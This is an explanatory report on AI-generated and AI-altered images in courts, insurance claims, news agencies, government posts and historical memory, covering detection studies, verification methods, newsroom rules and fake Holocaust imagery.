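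Federal rule-makers have considered a stricter test in a draft known as Rule 901(c). A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. In May 2025 the judicial advisory committee on evidence rules kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. It put forward a different proposal, Rule 707, which was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Rule 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony. It concerns output known to come from a machine, such as a computer's analysis of an accident, and would not cover a fake passed off as a photograph. Neither rule is in force as of December 2026.

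The first step in the Rule 901(c) draft is meant to block the liar's dividend by preventing lawyers from casting doubt on every damaging photograph merely by saying "deepfake". The experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that an opponent would find it hard to meet this step by pointing to the picture alone. An honest opponent would usually need other evidence, such as the original file, a second photograph of the same scene or a witness who was there. A party with little money may not be able to get these in time, particularly when the other side controls the phone that supposedly took the picture.

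### Damage claims

Insurers and online shops decide many small claims from photographs alone, because sending someone to look would cost more than the claim is worth. *The Democratization of AI Image Generation* (Ananda Kumar, 2025) describes a widely shared demonstration in which someone asked an AI system to add scratches and a small dent to a photograph of an undamaged car bumper. Like other AI-altered photographs, such a picture is hard to detect because only the damage is fake.

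Another demonstration showed a receipt for a meal at a real San Francisco steakhouse, listing dishes, tax and total. The people who posted these pictures were showing off what the tools could do and had not filed claims. Ananda Kumar reports that by April 2025 people were using ChatGPT to fake accident photographs and receipts for insurance fraud, but the news story behind this relied on social media posts, so it is weak evidence of how much money insurers lost. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 report on customers who allegedly sent shops AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The platforms and service centres involved said they could not tell whether AI had altered the images. If so, they cannot count the cases either, and any published total for this kind of fraud deserves suspicion.

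Larger claims may involve medical images. Dennstädt reports in *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images* that laypeople can now make anatomically plausible X-rays from a text request, and that researchers fear insurance fraud and legal disputes. The radiologists in AuntMinnie's report did well with X-rays, so the danger probably depends on the generator. Unlike with a photograph of a spoiled chicken, an insurer can also avoid having to judge whether an X-ray is real by requesting the scan directly from the hospital.

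### Fake notices, receipts and screenshots

Older image generators garbled text, which for a while made documents hard to fake, but newer ones can write a whole page. For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 to make 600 images of documents containing false claims, in Chinese and English. They made 100 of each of six kinds: news layouts, official notices, app and web pages, records such as certificates and receipts, charts, and school materials such as exam papers. Some looked like clean screenshots, and others like scans, faxes, cropped reposts or photographs of a screen. The researchers added 450 real images of the same kinds to measure false alarms.

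This danger has been called "synthetic credibility". A forged notice that an exam has been postponed looks trustworthy because it copies the layout of real notices, and marks of scanning or reposting suggest that ordinary people have passed it on. These marks also provide an innocent explanation for defects. A blurred letter that would look suspicious in a clean screenshot looks normal in a photograph of a screen.

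Fifteen AI models recognised 31.2% of the fakes on average, and only 18.1% of those that looked like photographs of a screen. When the researchers limited each model to wrongly flagging at most 5% of the real pictures, the average dropped to 10.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the rest, catching 69.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 4% of the real pictures. Meta's Llama 3.2 caught 86.3%, but it called most pictures fake, including 79.6% of the real ones.

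When the models accepted a fake, two-thirds of their explanations mentioned a structured layout or template, and 61% mentioned the look of a screenshot or app. They were treating features that the forger had copied as evidence that the image was real. Such explanations do not necessarily show what caused a verdict, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models trusted images because of their type.

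Twenty university students judged 200 of the pictures, with five students judging each one. Individually, they caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real documents. A majority vote of the five raised the share of fakes caught only to 63.0% and lowered false rejections to 27.0%.

Commercial detectors did better. The best, from Hive, caught 75.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the real pictures, or about 4 of 450. Two years earlier, Hive's tool had caught 9 of Gosselin's 48 fake blots, so a detector's result on one kind of picture is a poor guide to its result on another. All 600 fakes in Yang and colleagues' test came from one generator, because they found no other that could make such documents reliably at the time. A detector that has learned that generator's traces may do worse once forgers can use others.

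Whether AI generated a receipt or notice does not determine whether its contents are true. Yang and colleagues treat every generated document as untrustworthy, which is a fair simplification for a test. For an actual decision, the truth of the claim matters more than how the image was made, and the claim is often easy to check. A school can confirm whether it moved an exam, and a bank can confirm whether a payment was made.

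### When an honest person is accused

Participants tested by Tan and colleagues rejected 35.8% of all real photographs and 51.3% of real receipts. They cited creases that did not seem to join up, warped paper and crooked lines of text, all of which are normal in a thermal receipt kept in a pocket. Telling such viewers to look harder for errors in the text would not help, because they were already doing so. Almost all of them wrote their comments in Chinese, and if many of the receipts came from other countries, unfamiliar formats may have added to their suspicion. If one receipt in twenty were fake, a clerk who judged as they did would reject about 487 genuine receipts for every 35 fake ones.

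Software that makes no mistakes in a test can still lead to false accusations. None of the four AI models wrongly flagged any of Tan and colleagues' 200 real photographs, but a model with a true error rate of 1% would make no mistakes on 200 photographs about one time in seven. At that rate, a shop that handled 10,000 claims, 50 of them fake, would wrongly flag about 100 honest customers, twice the number of fakes. Known error rates are higher for documents. The 15 models in Yang and colleagues' test wrongly flagged an average of 17.1% of the real pictures.

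Some people accused of submitting generated images can defend themselves more easily than others. A scientist with a raw file and a laboratory notebook can answer an editor within a day, although Luo and colleagues warn that a false alarm may still start an unnecessary investigation. A customer whose groceries arrived rotten has probably thrown them away, leaving the photograph as the only proof. Yang and colleagues write that nobody should be accused of fabrication solely because of a detector's output, and that a doubtful result should lead only to further checks.

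A shop that doubts a photograph can ask for a second one from another angle, the item itself or the payment record, and an honest customer can usually provide one of these. Such a request takes a genuine claimant a few minutes, while a refusal based on a detector's score denies them the whole claim and implies that they lied. Second photographs are also becoming easier to generate, so an insurer learns more by inspecting the car when the claim is large enough to justify it.

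## How do generated images mislead news audiences, and what do newsrooms do about it?

A picture editor in Hamburg cannot send someone to a street in Tehran during an air war to check a photograph, as an insurer could with a damaged car. The editor also often has only minutes to decide whether to use it. News organisations therefore depend on whoever supplied the picture, which may be a stranger on social media, a photo agency, a stock image library or a government press office. False pictures have reached audiences from all of these sources. Some began as real but blurry pictures that somebody had tried to make clearer.

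### Agency pictures from the war in Iran

A news photograph often passes through several companies before a reader sees it. According to Kaptur's *A question of trust*, an essay on a photo-industry blog, the photographer sends it to an agency, a second agency resells it in another country, and a newspaper or broadcaster licenses it from there. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, handles about 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies. Looking at each one for a minute would take 125 people working eight hours a day. Agencies therefore check a new supplier once and then trust what it sends.

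In early 2026, fakes from the Iranian agency SalamPix got through this system. Its pictures went to the French agency Abaca Press, then to ANP and three German picture agencies, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. Der Spiegel, the Dutch broadcaster RTL and Deutsche Welle (DW) published some of them. They included an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier and an explosion in a Tehran street.

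The Belgian agency Belga raised the first doubts. ANP then examined the files, found several signs that pictures were not authentic, and removed everything from SalamPix, about 1,000 images. RTL took down three pictures and told its audience which ones and why. Der Spiegel had a forensics firm, Neuramancer, examine five suspect images. The firm judged three probably AI-generated and found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth. Picture agencies sent clients "kill notices", instructions to stop using a picture. An Iranian photographer later admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards without saying where they came from.

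Some of the fakes had flaws that anyone could have seen by zooming in. Baig and Kietzmann, who work for DW, point to a street scene in which the writing on a wall belongs to no language, and to a gunman whose shoes don't match and whose hand is missing a piece between the thumb and fingers. But DW receives about 140,000 agency pictures a day, and flaws are much easier to find once somebody has said that a picture is suspect. Better fakes from the same supplier may still be in archives. DW also found deformed hands in a SalamPix picture that supposedly showed a protest in November 2022, so the problem may have begun several years before it was discovered.

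Propaganda probably doesn't explain all of these pictures. The caption on the gunman picture said that Iranian security forces were firing on protesters, a message the Revolutionary Guards would be unlikely to choose. Newsrooms wanted pictures of the protests and few photographers could take them, so a supplier also had a commercial reason to invent some.

Under a principle known as agency privilege, German courts generally let publishers rely on recognised agencies without checking every item, unless they have a concrete reason for doubt. Some German magazines have reportedly asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake. Paul Melcher, who wrote the Kaptur essay, objects that this would give publishers less reason to check images closely. He would prefer the whole supply chain to share responsibility, and notes that this chain exposed and withdrew the fakes. It did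 so after publication, however, and a correction under an old article reaches few of the people who saw the picture when it was news.

News agencies distributed faked photographs before image generators existed. In 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards added a missile to a photograph of a launch to hide a misfire, and the picture reached front pages worldwide through Agence France-Presse. Accidental publication of AI-generated content seems to be growing more common. Kaptur cites a 2026 survey of 534 people in the German picture industry by Lars Bauernschmitt of Hannover's university of applied sciences. In it, 23.6% of media outlets reported having published such content by accident, up from 18.6% a year earlier. Outlets can report only the fakes they have discovered, so the true share may be higher.

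Stock libraries pose a different risk because some openly sell generated images. In 2023 Adobe Stock offered AI-made pictures of the war in Gaza. Its catalogue labelled them as AI-generated, but several small websites published them without saying so. German picture agencies have mostly avoided selling such images. Of the twelve that gave Bauernschmitt figures, only two offered AI images, which made up 0.015% of the twelve agencies' combined stock.

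### Sharpened pictures of a shooting

On 24 January 2026 federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, during protests against immigration enforcement in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting. Someone used an AI system to sharpen a blurry frame from one of the videos, and the resulting image spread across Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads.

The AI-sharpened picture of the Minneapolis shooting looks like a press photograph at first glance. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compares it with the original frame and shows that one agent has no head or hands and that a leg has merged with a gun on the ground. Senator Dick Durbin nevertheless displayed it in a speech on the Senate floor. His office admitted the mistake the next day and said that staff had not realised the image "had been slightly edited", according to The Peninsula's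 *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026).

"Enhancing" a picture this way cannot recover what the camera missed. If a program makes a frame four times wider and four times taller, it has to supply fifteen new pixels for every one the camera recorded. Older software fills the gaps by blending neighbouring pixels, which leaves the picture soft. A generative model fills them with whatever its training pictures make likely. Many different scenes could have produced the same blurry frame, but the model draws one of them in crisp detail, and nothing in the picture shows which parts are guesses.

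In this case the guesses concerned the most disputed fact. Trump administration officials had said that Pretti threatened the agents. Some people who saw the sharpened image thought he was holding a weapon, but verified footage showed a phone. Viewers can see that blurry footage is uncertain, but a sharpened image may lead them to settle the question from a detail that a program made up.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo*, 2026) that the image is harder to discuss than a complete fake because it mixes real and invented elements. Someone who points out the alteration can seem to be siding with the agents, although the shooting happened much as the picture suggests.

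The newspaper found that no credible news outlet had published the sharpened frame. However, the American cable channel MS NOW did show a version of Pretti's staff portrait in which AI had broadened his shoulders, among other changes. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the channel had taken the image from the internet without noticing the edit. Critics then accused MS NOW of making him more handsome on purpose. The portrait had no bearing on how he died, but it gave people who distrusted the coverage a real error to point to.

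Another Minneapolis case did more direct harm. After an agent shot and killed Renee Good on 7 January, social media users asked AI systems to remove the mask from a picture of him. The mask left almost nothing to enhance, so the systems generated plausible faces, and people then accused the wrong man. The Minnesota Star Tribune later identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, who did not resemble the original generated picture.

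### Pictures altered by governments

On 22 January 2026 federal officers arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. About half an hour later the White House posted the same picture, altered to show her sobbing, and called her a "far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance reposted it.

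Because the original was already public, reporters could show within hours that the picture was false. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) used image search engines to trace each version to its earliest appearance, one on Noem's account and the other on the White House's. The Intercept also ran the crying version through SynthID, Google's system for detecting hidden marks that its AI tools leave in pictures. The first test indicated that Google's AI had altered the image. Later tests gave inconsistent results, and one indicated that the image was authentic. The Intercept corrected its article and headline, and Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. Reporters didn't need SynthID to show that the picture was false, since anyone could compare the two faces, but an outlet relying only on the watermark would have had to retract its story.

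The White House did not correct the picture. When CBS News asked about it, the press office replied with a link to a spokesman's post that called it a meme and promised that "the memes will continue," according to *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. But the original post gave no sign that it was a joke, and a photograph of an arrest on a government account looks like a record. X later attached a note saying the photograph had been altered, and Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest. Her lawyer argued that the picture could prejudice jurors. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, told The Intercept that a judge would be unlikely to impose a meaningful sanction.

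Editors have traditionally assumed that a government's own photographs show real scenes, even if the selection is biased. That assumption is now unsafe in several countries. During the Iran war, the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite images of a US radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, taken from the previous year. Few people know what a bombed radar looks like from space, so most viewers had little to compare the picture with.

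Later in 2026, President Trump shared an apparently altered picture of Chinese president Xi Jinping's arrival in Washington. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* compares it with photographs that agency photographers took at the ceremony, in which Trump grimaces as a bomber flies overhead. Independent photographers matter most at staged events like this, because when a government supplies the only pictures, there are no others to compare them with.

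### How a verification desk checks a picture

A newsroom's verification desk is a small team that tries to find out where a picture came from and what it shows. Much of its method predates AI, because the most common fake used to be an old photograph with a new caption.

Fact-checkers usually start by tracing where a picture came from. Reverse image search finds earlier copies, and the earliest often has a different date or caption. Checkers then look at the first account to post the picture. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends reading that account's posting history for other dubious material. Checkers can also message the owner, who may send the original file and, if they took the picture, can usually say where they were standing.

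The checker then compares shop signs, road markings, hills and the spacing of windows with satellite images and other photographs of the supposed location. This can reveal, for example, that buildings captioned as being in Qatar are in Bahrain.

Shadows help with the time. On flat ground, a vertical object and its shadow give the height of the sun above the horizon:

shadow length = height of object / tan(sun's elevation)

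At midday, when the sun is highest, its elevation is

90° − latitude + declination

for places north of the tropics. The declination is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day, and it is negative in the northern winter. Take a photograph that supposedly shows Tehran on 8 January. The city lies at about 35.7° north and the declination that day is about −22.3°, so the sun never climbs above 32°. A person 1.75 metres tall then casts a shadow of at least 2.8 metres. If the people in the picture have shadows shorter than themselves, the date or the place is wrong, or no sun ever lit the scene. The direction of the shadows, compared with a street whose orientation is known, narrows the hour. Sloping ground and a tilted camera can distort the measurement, so checkers look for large mismatches.

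Other footage is often the strongest check, because a forger who can make one convincing picture would still need several that agree with one another and with what bystanders filmed. Several people filmed Pretti's shooting from different positions, and the open-source investigation group Bellingcat lined up the videos so that viewers could see the same moment from more than one side. Lead Stories' *Flawed AI-Enhanced Image of ICE Encounter with Alex Pretti* (2026) answered the claim about a weapon by going through the original videos frame by frame.

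Finally, newsrooms can examine the file itself. Its metadata may give the camera, the time and the editing software, and enlarging the image may reveal impossible details. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) points out repeated shapes in an image that supposedly showed wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school. Original files are better to work from than copies. Malachy Browne, who directs the New York Times' visual investigations team, told CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* that copying can change a video's frame rate, causing an investigator to miss a detonation that lasts a fraction of a second.

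Marks of AI in a file need the same care. In late 2026, people thought a photograph of the American congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father was fake because it carried an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that the mark came from an edit that hid parts of the room to protect the family's privacy. An unaltered version later confirmed that the photograph was real. The watermark correctly recorded that AI had been used on the file, but it didn't show whether the change mattered.

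Henk van Ess, who trains journalists in these methods, estimates that people do 60 to 70% of the work. The figure is his impression, not a measurement, but it fits these cases, in which finding the original settled more than any detector did.

### What has become harder

Van Ess considers small changes to real photographs the hardest fakes to spot. In his example, a forger takes a genuine picture of an atrocity and alters only the badge on a soldier's uniform. The location and shadows are right, other footage shows the same scene, and about 99% of the picture is real. The picture would pass every check just described, yet it would lead viewers to blame the wrong army. Only the original photograph, or another clear view of the badge, would expose the change.

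Landmarks that match a real place are also weaker evidence that a picture is authentic than they used to be. A match once showed that a camera had been there, because few people could fake such a scene convincingly. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* warns that generators now imitate real locations. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, means investigation using publicly available material.) A mismatch can still disprove a picture.

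Journalists often have less to compare pictures with than they used to. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told CJR that investigators had large amounts of material from Syria and Ukraine but far less from Gaza and Iran. She thinks one reason is that people who commit abuses have learned how dangerous video is to them. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. In July Google added an image generator to Google Earth that could produce false satellite views, then quickly withdrew it after journalists and others protested. Krishna Karra of Bloomberg said that during the Iran war the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite images that were partly AI-enlarged or recoloured versions of another company's.

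Van Ess writes in GIJN's *Guide du journaliste pour détecter les contenus générés par l'IA* that traditional checking takes hours or days, while making a fake takes minutes. After the Minneapolis shootings, Bellingcat published each finding on social media as soon as it had verified it, because it expected the government to put out false accounts before a full article was ready. Publishing early is risky, though. After the explosion at the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza in October 2023, several investigation teams reached conflicting conclusions about who was responsible, even though the videos they studied were real, and some had to correct their work.

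Imogen Piper of the Washington Post worries less about exposing fakes than about convincing people that real pictures are real. After Israeli strikes on Tehran in June 2025, Iranian fact-checkers expected many recycled pictures but instead found genuine ones that people were calling fake. EDMO's *The first AI war* describes a photograph of a corpse in the rubble that some users said was from Syria, although it came from Tehran. Such mistakes also add to the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne explains that his team responds by showing its evidence and reasoning along with its conclusions. Readers who are willing to follow the steps can then judge them for themselves.

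### What the written rules allow

News organisations largely agree that a generated image must not appear as a news photograph, but they differ over illustrations and over how much AI may do to a real photograph. AP, the American news agency, published image rules in 2023. The Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, adopted guidelines on 1 November 2026, which Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026) summarises. The Signal's *Developing a negative* reports the positions of two Canadian newspapers. World Press Photo, the Dutch foundation behind the best-known photojournalism contest, explains its 2026 rules in *What counts as manipulation*.

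| Organisation | Banned | Allowed, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Using generative AI to add or remove any element of a photograph; sending out generated images suspected or proven to be false depictions of reality | A generated illustration or artwork that is itself the subject of a story, clearly labelled in the caption |
| Asahi Shimbun | Publishing images or video that its reporters made with AI | AI help with supporting tasks and organising material; readers get an explanation when AI played a large part in generating content |
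| Globe and Mail | AI imagery in news stories | AI images with features, labelled "AI-generated image" or "AI-generated illustration" |
| Toronto Star | AI imagery in news stories | Possible future use with features |
| World Press Photo | Generated images, generative fill, AI enlarging tools | Limited noise reduction, automatic adjustment of colour and contrast, selecting objects for local adjustments |

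World Press Photo gives the clearest test. A tool must not significantly change the image as a whole, add information or remove information that the camera captured. AI enlarging fails this test because, like the sharpening of the Pretti frame, it adds detail that the camera did not capture. Noise reduction is a borderline case because the software estimates what lay beneath the grain, so the organisers and jury decide how much is allowed.

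World Press Photo can also enforce its rules. Its *Verification process* requires entrants who reach the later rounds to submit the raw file or, if they have only JPEGs, at least seven consecutive frames with the entry in the middle. A forger would then have to fake the moments before and after the picture as well. A news desk covering an air strike rarely has the weeks that a contest can allow for this, but an agency could ask the same of a new supplier before admitting it.

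Editing software is making a strict ban harder to follow. In November 2026 the New York Times emailed its freelance photographers, telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), the email warned that the program uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and that a photograph's metadata could identify it as AI-generated. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, says its programs add these labels automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, because the law requires it, and that users can't turn them off. A photographer who removed a speck of dust with one of these tools could therefore deliver an authentic picture with an AI label. Avoiding Photoshop 2027 is a stopgap, since other editing software is likely to adopt similar tools and labels.

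Rules also change under pressure. World Press Photo planned to admit generated images to its Open Format category, but after photographers objected it reversed the decision within days, according to its *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories*. Publishers, by contrast, appear to be moving toward generated images. In Bauernschmitt's survey, 56.6% of media outlets planned to use AI-generated images or video deliberately, up from 46.2% a year before.

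### Generated illustrations of real suffering

In 2021 Colombian police violently suppressed nationwide protests. Two years later Amnesty International's Norwegian branch marked the anniversary on social media with generated images, including one of police dragging away a young woman draped in the Colombian flag. Amnesty labelled the images as AI-generated in small print. Viewers noticed that the flag's colours were in the wrong order and that the police uniforms were out of date. Photojournalists and others criticised Amnesty, which removed the images and said it did not want the argument to distract from the victims.

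Amnesty had a serious reason for using generated images. Colombian protesters had faced violence and prosecution, and a photograph, unlike a generated image, could help the authorities identify them. The images carried a disclosure, and the abuses they illustrated had really happened.

Amnesty's critics replied that the protests had produced many real photographs, some taken at great risk, and that an organisation that relies on documented evidence for its influence was publishing pictures of events no one had witnessed. A government accused of abuses could point to the pictures and ask what else Amnesty had made up. The wrong flag made it easier to raise such doubts, because it showed that nobody had checked the pictures against the country they were supposed to depict.

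Disclosure solves only part of this problem, because a caption or small print can disappear when somebody crops or reposts a picture. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, generated pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, which had not happened, and openly said he had done so. The pictures spread far beyond the people who had read his explanation. The VII Foundation's *Photojournalism in the Age of AI* describes them as seeming to document "a near future". Amnesty's images had the same weakness, with the added difficulty that viewers already knew such arrests had happened.

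Amnesty's reason supports hiding the protesters' identities, but that doesn't require a picture that looks like a photograph. A drawing would have protected them as well, and viewers would not have mistaken it for evidence. Newspapers have long printed sketches from courtrooms that bar cameras, and readers understand that an artist made them. Photographs taken from behind or with the faces blurred would have kept the connection to a real event, although blurring can fail if clothing or a tattoo identifies someone.

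AI can help with that last problem without inventing the scene. For the 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, about people fleeing the persecution of gay men, the filmmakers digitally covered the faces of those at risk with the faces of volunteers. They told viewers about the disguise and left its edges slightly soft so that it could be seen. The footage still records the people's real movements and surroundings. AP's ban on adding or removing any element with generative AI would exclude the technique from its photographs. That is a reasonable rule for a news agency, because its pictures appear in thousands of outlets without a film around them to explain the change.

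Some editors defend generated illustrations for more ordinary reasons. Researchers writing for CFOM, a British centre for the study of media freedom, spoke to dozens of photo editors and other specialists in the Netherlands. They acknowledge that the technology can save money and allow creative experiments, but note that a news photograph implies authenticity more strongly than text does. This matters less for a feature about, say, insomnia, where nobody expects the sleepless woman in the picture to be a particular person. Such features have used stock photographs of models for decades.

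The case for using AI images is much weaker when the subject is a particular war, protest or crime, because readers have reason to take a realistic picture as information about it. In its policy toolkit, the American journalism institute Poynter (2025) leaves each newsroom to decide whether to ban AI images or allow them with disclosure. A newsroom that allows them could reasonably require any generated picture of a real event to look obviously drawn, so that readers can still tell it is an illustration after someone has cropped off the label.

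## What goes wrong when generated images stand in for the past?

An editor who decides against a generated picture of a protest can usually find a real photograph instead. But much of the past was never photographed, because nobody had a camera or because the people who did photographed other things. An image generator will still produce a picture of those scenes, often made to look like a worn old print.

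### Grain, fading and poses

In an old photograph, the grain comes from silver in the film, the yellowing from age, and the stiff pose sometimes from a long exposure that required the sitter to keep still. An image generator reproduces these features without any of their causes. Its training data contain many scanned photographs with captions that mention an early decade, and most of them are grey, soft and posed, so the network learns to associate early dates with that look. If the program uses guidance, it also exaggerates the differences that the date makes to the image, as it does with a painter's name.

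*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) measured how strong this effect is. The study combined 100 everyday activities, such as farming or listening to music, with ten periods from the 17th century to the present. Three generators each made ten images for every combination, 30,000 in all, from requests such as "A person listening to music in the 1930s" that left the style open. Software that had correctly labelled 89% of a set of test pictures then sorted the images by style. The table shows the most common style for five of the periods. For the last column, the researchers asked the generator SDXL for photorealism and discouraged black and white.

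| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL | SDXL, asked for photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88% | Painting, 86% | Engraving, 93% | Engraving, 83% |
| 1910s | Black-and-white photo, 75% | Black-and-white photo, 82% | Black-and-white photo, 73% | Painting, 78% |
| 1930s | Black-and-white photo, 77% | Black-and-white photo, 79% | Black-and-white photo, 73% | Painting, 51% |
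| 1950s | Black-and-white photo, 50% | Black-and-white photo, 54% | Black-and-white photo, 66% | Illustration, 82% |
| 1970s | Colour photo, 91% | Colour photo, 85% | Colour photo, 33% | Illustration, 70% |

A photograph from the 1910s would probably be black and white, but the prompts had not specified a photograph. When prompts did specify photorealism, SDXL mostly produced paintings and illustrations, so users cannot easily override a generator's defaults.

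The generators were less accurate with objects, giving people headphones in the 18th century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. To count such errors, the researchers had a language model list objects that would be out of place, and three AI models voted on whether each one appeared. This method flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images of the 19th century and 25% of its images of the 1930s. The vote agreed with human judges on only 75% of images, so these percentages are rough. Newer generators probably make fewer such mistakes, which would leave viewers with fewer clues that an image is generated.

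### Scenes that nobody photographed

The media scholar Roland Meyer told DW's *Spotting AI-generated 'historical' images* (2026) that the idea of using AI to fill gaps in the historical record is "a deceptive promise". In his view, a generator mainly repeats the clichés of earlier depictions, so its pictures show how people today expect the past to look.

People who fake historical images also have practical reasons to choose scenes that nobody photographed. Viewers can compare a fake of a famous photograph with the original, but an invented scene has no original. A new picture probably also attracts more attention than a familiar one.

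Concentration camps are a clear example. Genuine wartime photographs from inside Auschwitz are rare, as Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* points out, and SS men took most of those that survive. They had little reason to photograph prisoners comforting one another. In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin (2026) examined 100 AI-made Facebook posts about the camps from June to August 2026, half of them still images and half videos. A third showed solidarity among prisoners, 28% showed grateful prisoners with their liberators, and 24% focused on children. Only 11% showed dead or badly injured prisoners. Barbed wire or fences appeared in 69%, wooden barracks in 65% and deep mud in 45%, and 61% were in black and white. Possin began with searches for the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg, added posts that Facebook suggested, and avoided taking too many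 from one account, so his figures cannot be applied to Facebook as a whole.

Other fakes attach an invented face to a real person. Summers reports in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* on a Facebook post with a vintage-looking portrait, supposedly of Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, at age eight. Kraus said that the boy was not him and lacked the glasses he wore at that age. According to the accompanying story, he was deported to Auschwitz, but in fact his train never arrived there because a bridge had been bombed. The portrait did not make up for a lack of real photographs, since one shows him with his family in Budapest in 1948.

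DW's experts worry most about periods when cameras existed. Few people will believe in footage of ancient Pompeii, but security-camera footage of the Chernobyl explosion sounds possible, and a video presented as such has circulated although no such recording exists. Another generated video shows American soldiers raising the flag on Iwo Jima in 1945. A Marine cameraman, Bill Genaust, filmed the real event in colour while standing near the photographer, although DW writes that the moment survives only in the well-known photograph. Anyone looking for Genaust's film may now have to pick it out from generated versions.

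### The memorials' open letter

On 13 January 2026, German concentration camp memorials, archives and museums published an open letter describing a surge of invented scenes, including reunions between prisoners and liberators and crying children behind barbed wire (Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026) gives the example of a curly-haired girl on a tricycle. Posts called her Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died at Auschwitz, but there is no record that she existed.

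The memorials named two motives. One is advertising income, since platforms share revenue with pages whose posts get many clicks. The other is revisionism, the attempt to blur the facts of the Nazi crimes or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators.

The evidence for the first motive is good. Amateur Photographer cites a BBC investigation that traced many of the pictures to a network of creators in Pakistan. One of them said that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it appealed to audiences in Britain, the United States and Europe. Possin found that 99 of the 100 posts he examined addressed English speakers. The accounts typically had about 8,400 followers. If income rose in proportion to followers, such a page would earn about $28 a month, which would explain why the operators post so much and take so little care. At least one page also changed its subject to suit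 the market. It started in 2024 as "Indah Setiani" and had become "Whispers of History" by the end of 2025.

Revisionism is harder to measure. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, told AFP about pictures of "well-fed prisoners", which suggest that the camps were not so bad. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026) also quotes a warning from the Anne Frank Educational Center in Frankfurt about AI content that denies the Holocaust or mocks its victims. Possin concluded that the posts in his collection romanticised the Holocaust more than they played it down, with hopeful stories of shared bread and rescued prisoners. But he searched Facebook for the names of camps, so he may have missed posts that mock the victims on other sites or without naming a camp.

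Even fakes made for money can help Holocaust deniers dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Neuengamme memorial, considers this more dangerous than the insult to the victims. Some fake accounts also copy memorials' texts and add to or falsify them, according to FAZ's *KI-Fakes zum Holocaust* (2026). A reader who recognises a correct sentence from a memorial's website may trust the invented picture beside it.

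The memorials asked platforms to act against such content before users complain, let users report it as misinformation, and exclude the accounts behind it from all revenue programmes. They also wanted platforms to label all AI-generated content, remove any that breaks this rule, and work with memorials and archives on better detection. The memorials said they do not oppose AI in historical education, but want society to agree on standards for it.

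Two weeks later, Groschek said that no American company had answered the letter. TikTok had replied that it wanted to stop the accounts from earning money and to introduce automated checks. Meta, which owns Facebook, did tell German television that it had deleted a number of reported accounts and that it bars users who break its rules from its revenue programmes, but added that AI content is technically hard to spot. Some posts about Hannelore were still online on the eve of Holocaust Remembrance Day, according to Digital Journal.

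By the summer, Meta had labelled 26 of the 50 still images in Possin's collection and 8 of the 50 videos. Nobody had made the same count before the letter, so it is unclear whether Meta's labelling had improved. No post in the collection had gone viral, and half had 115 likes or fewer. Groschek has described some sites where a new example appeared every minute, and Possin likewise sees the number of posts as the problem. On 9 August the Auschwitz Museum was still calling on platforms to restrict such pictures, which it said "replace authentic historical evidence with fiction".

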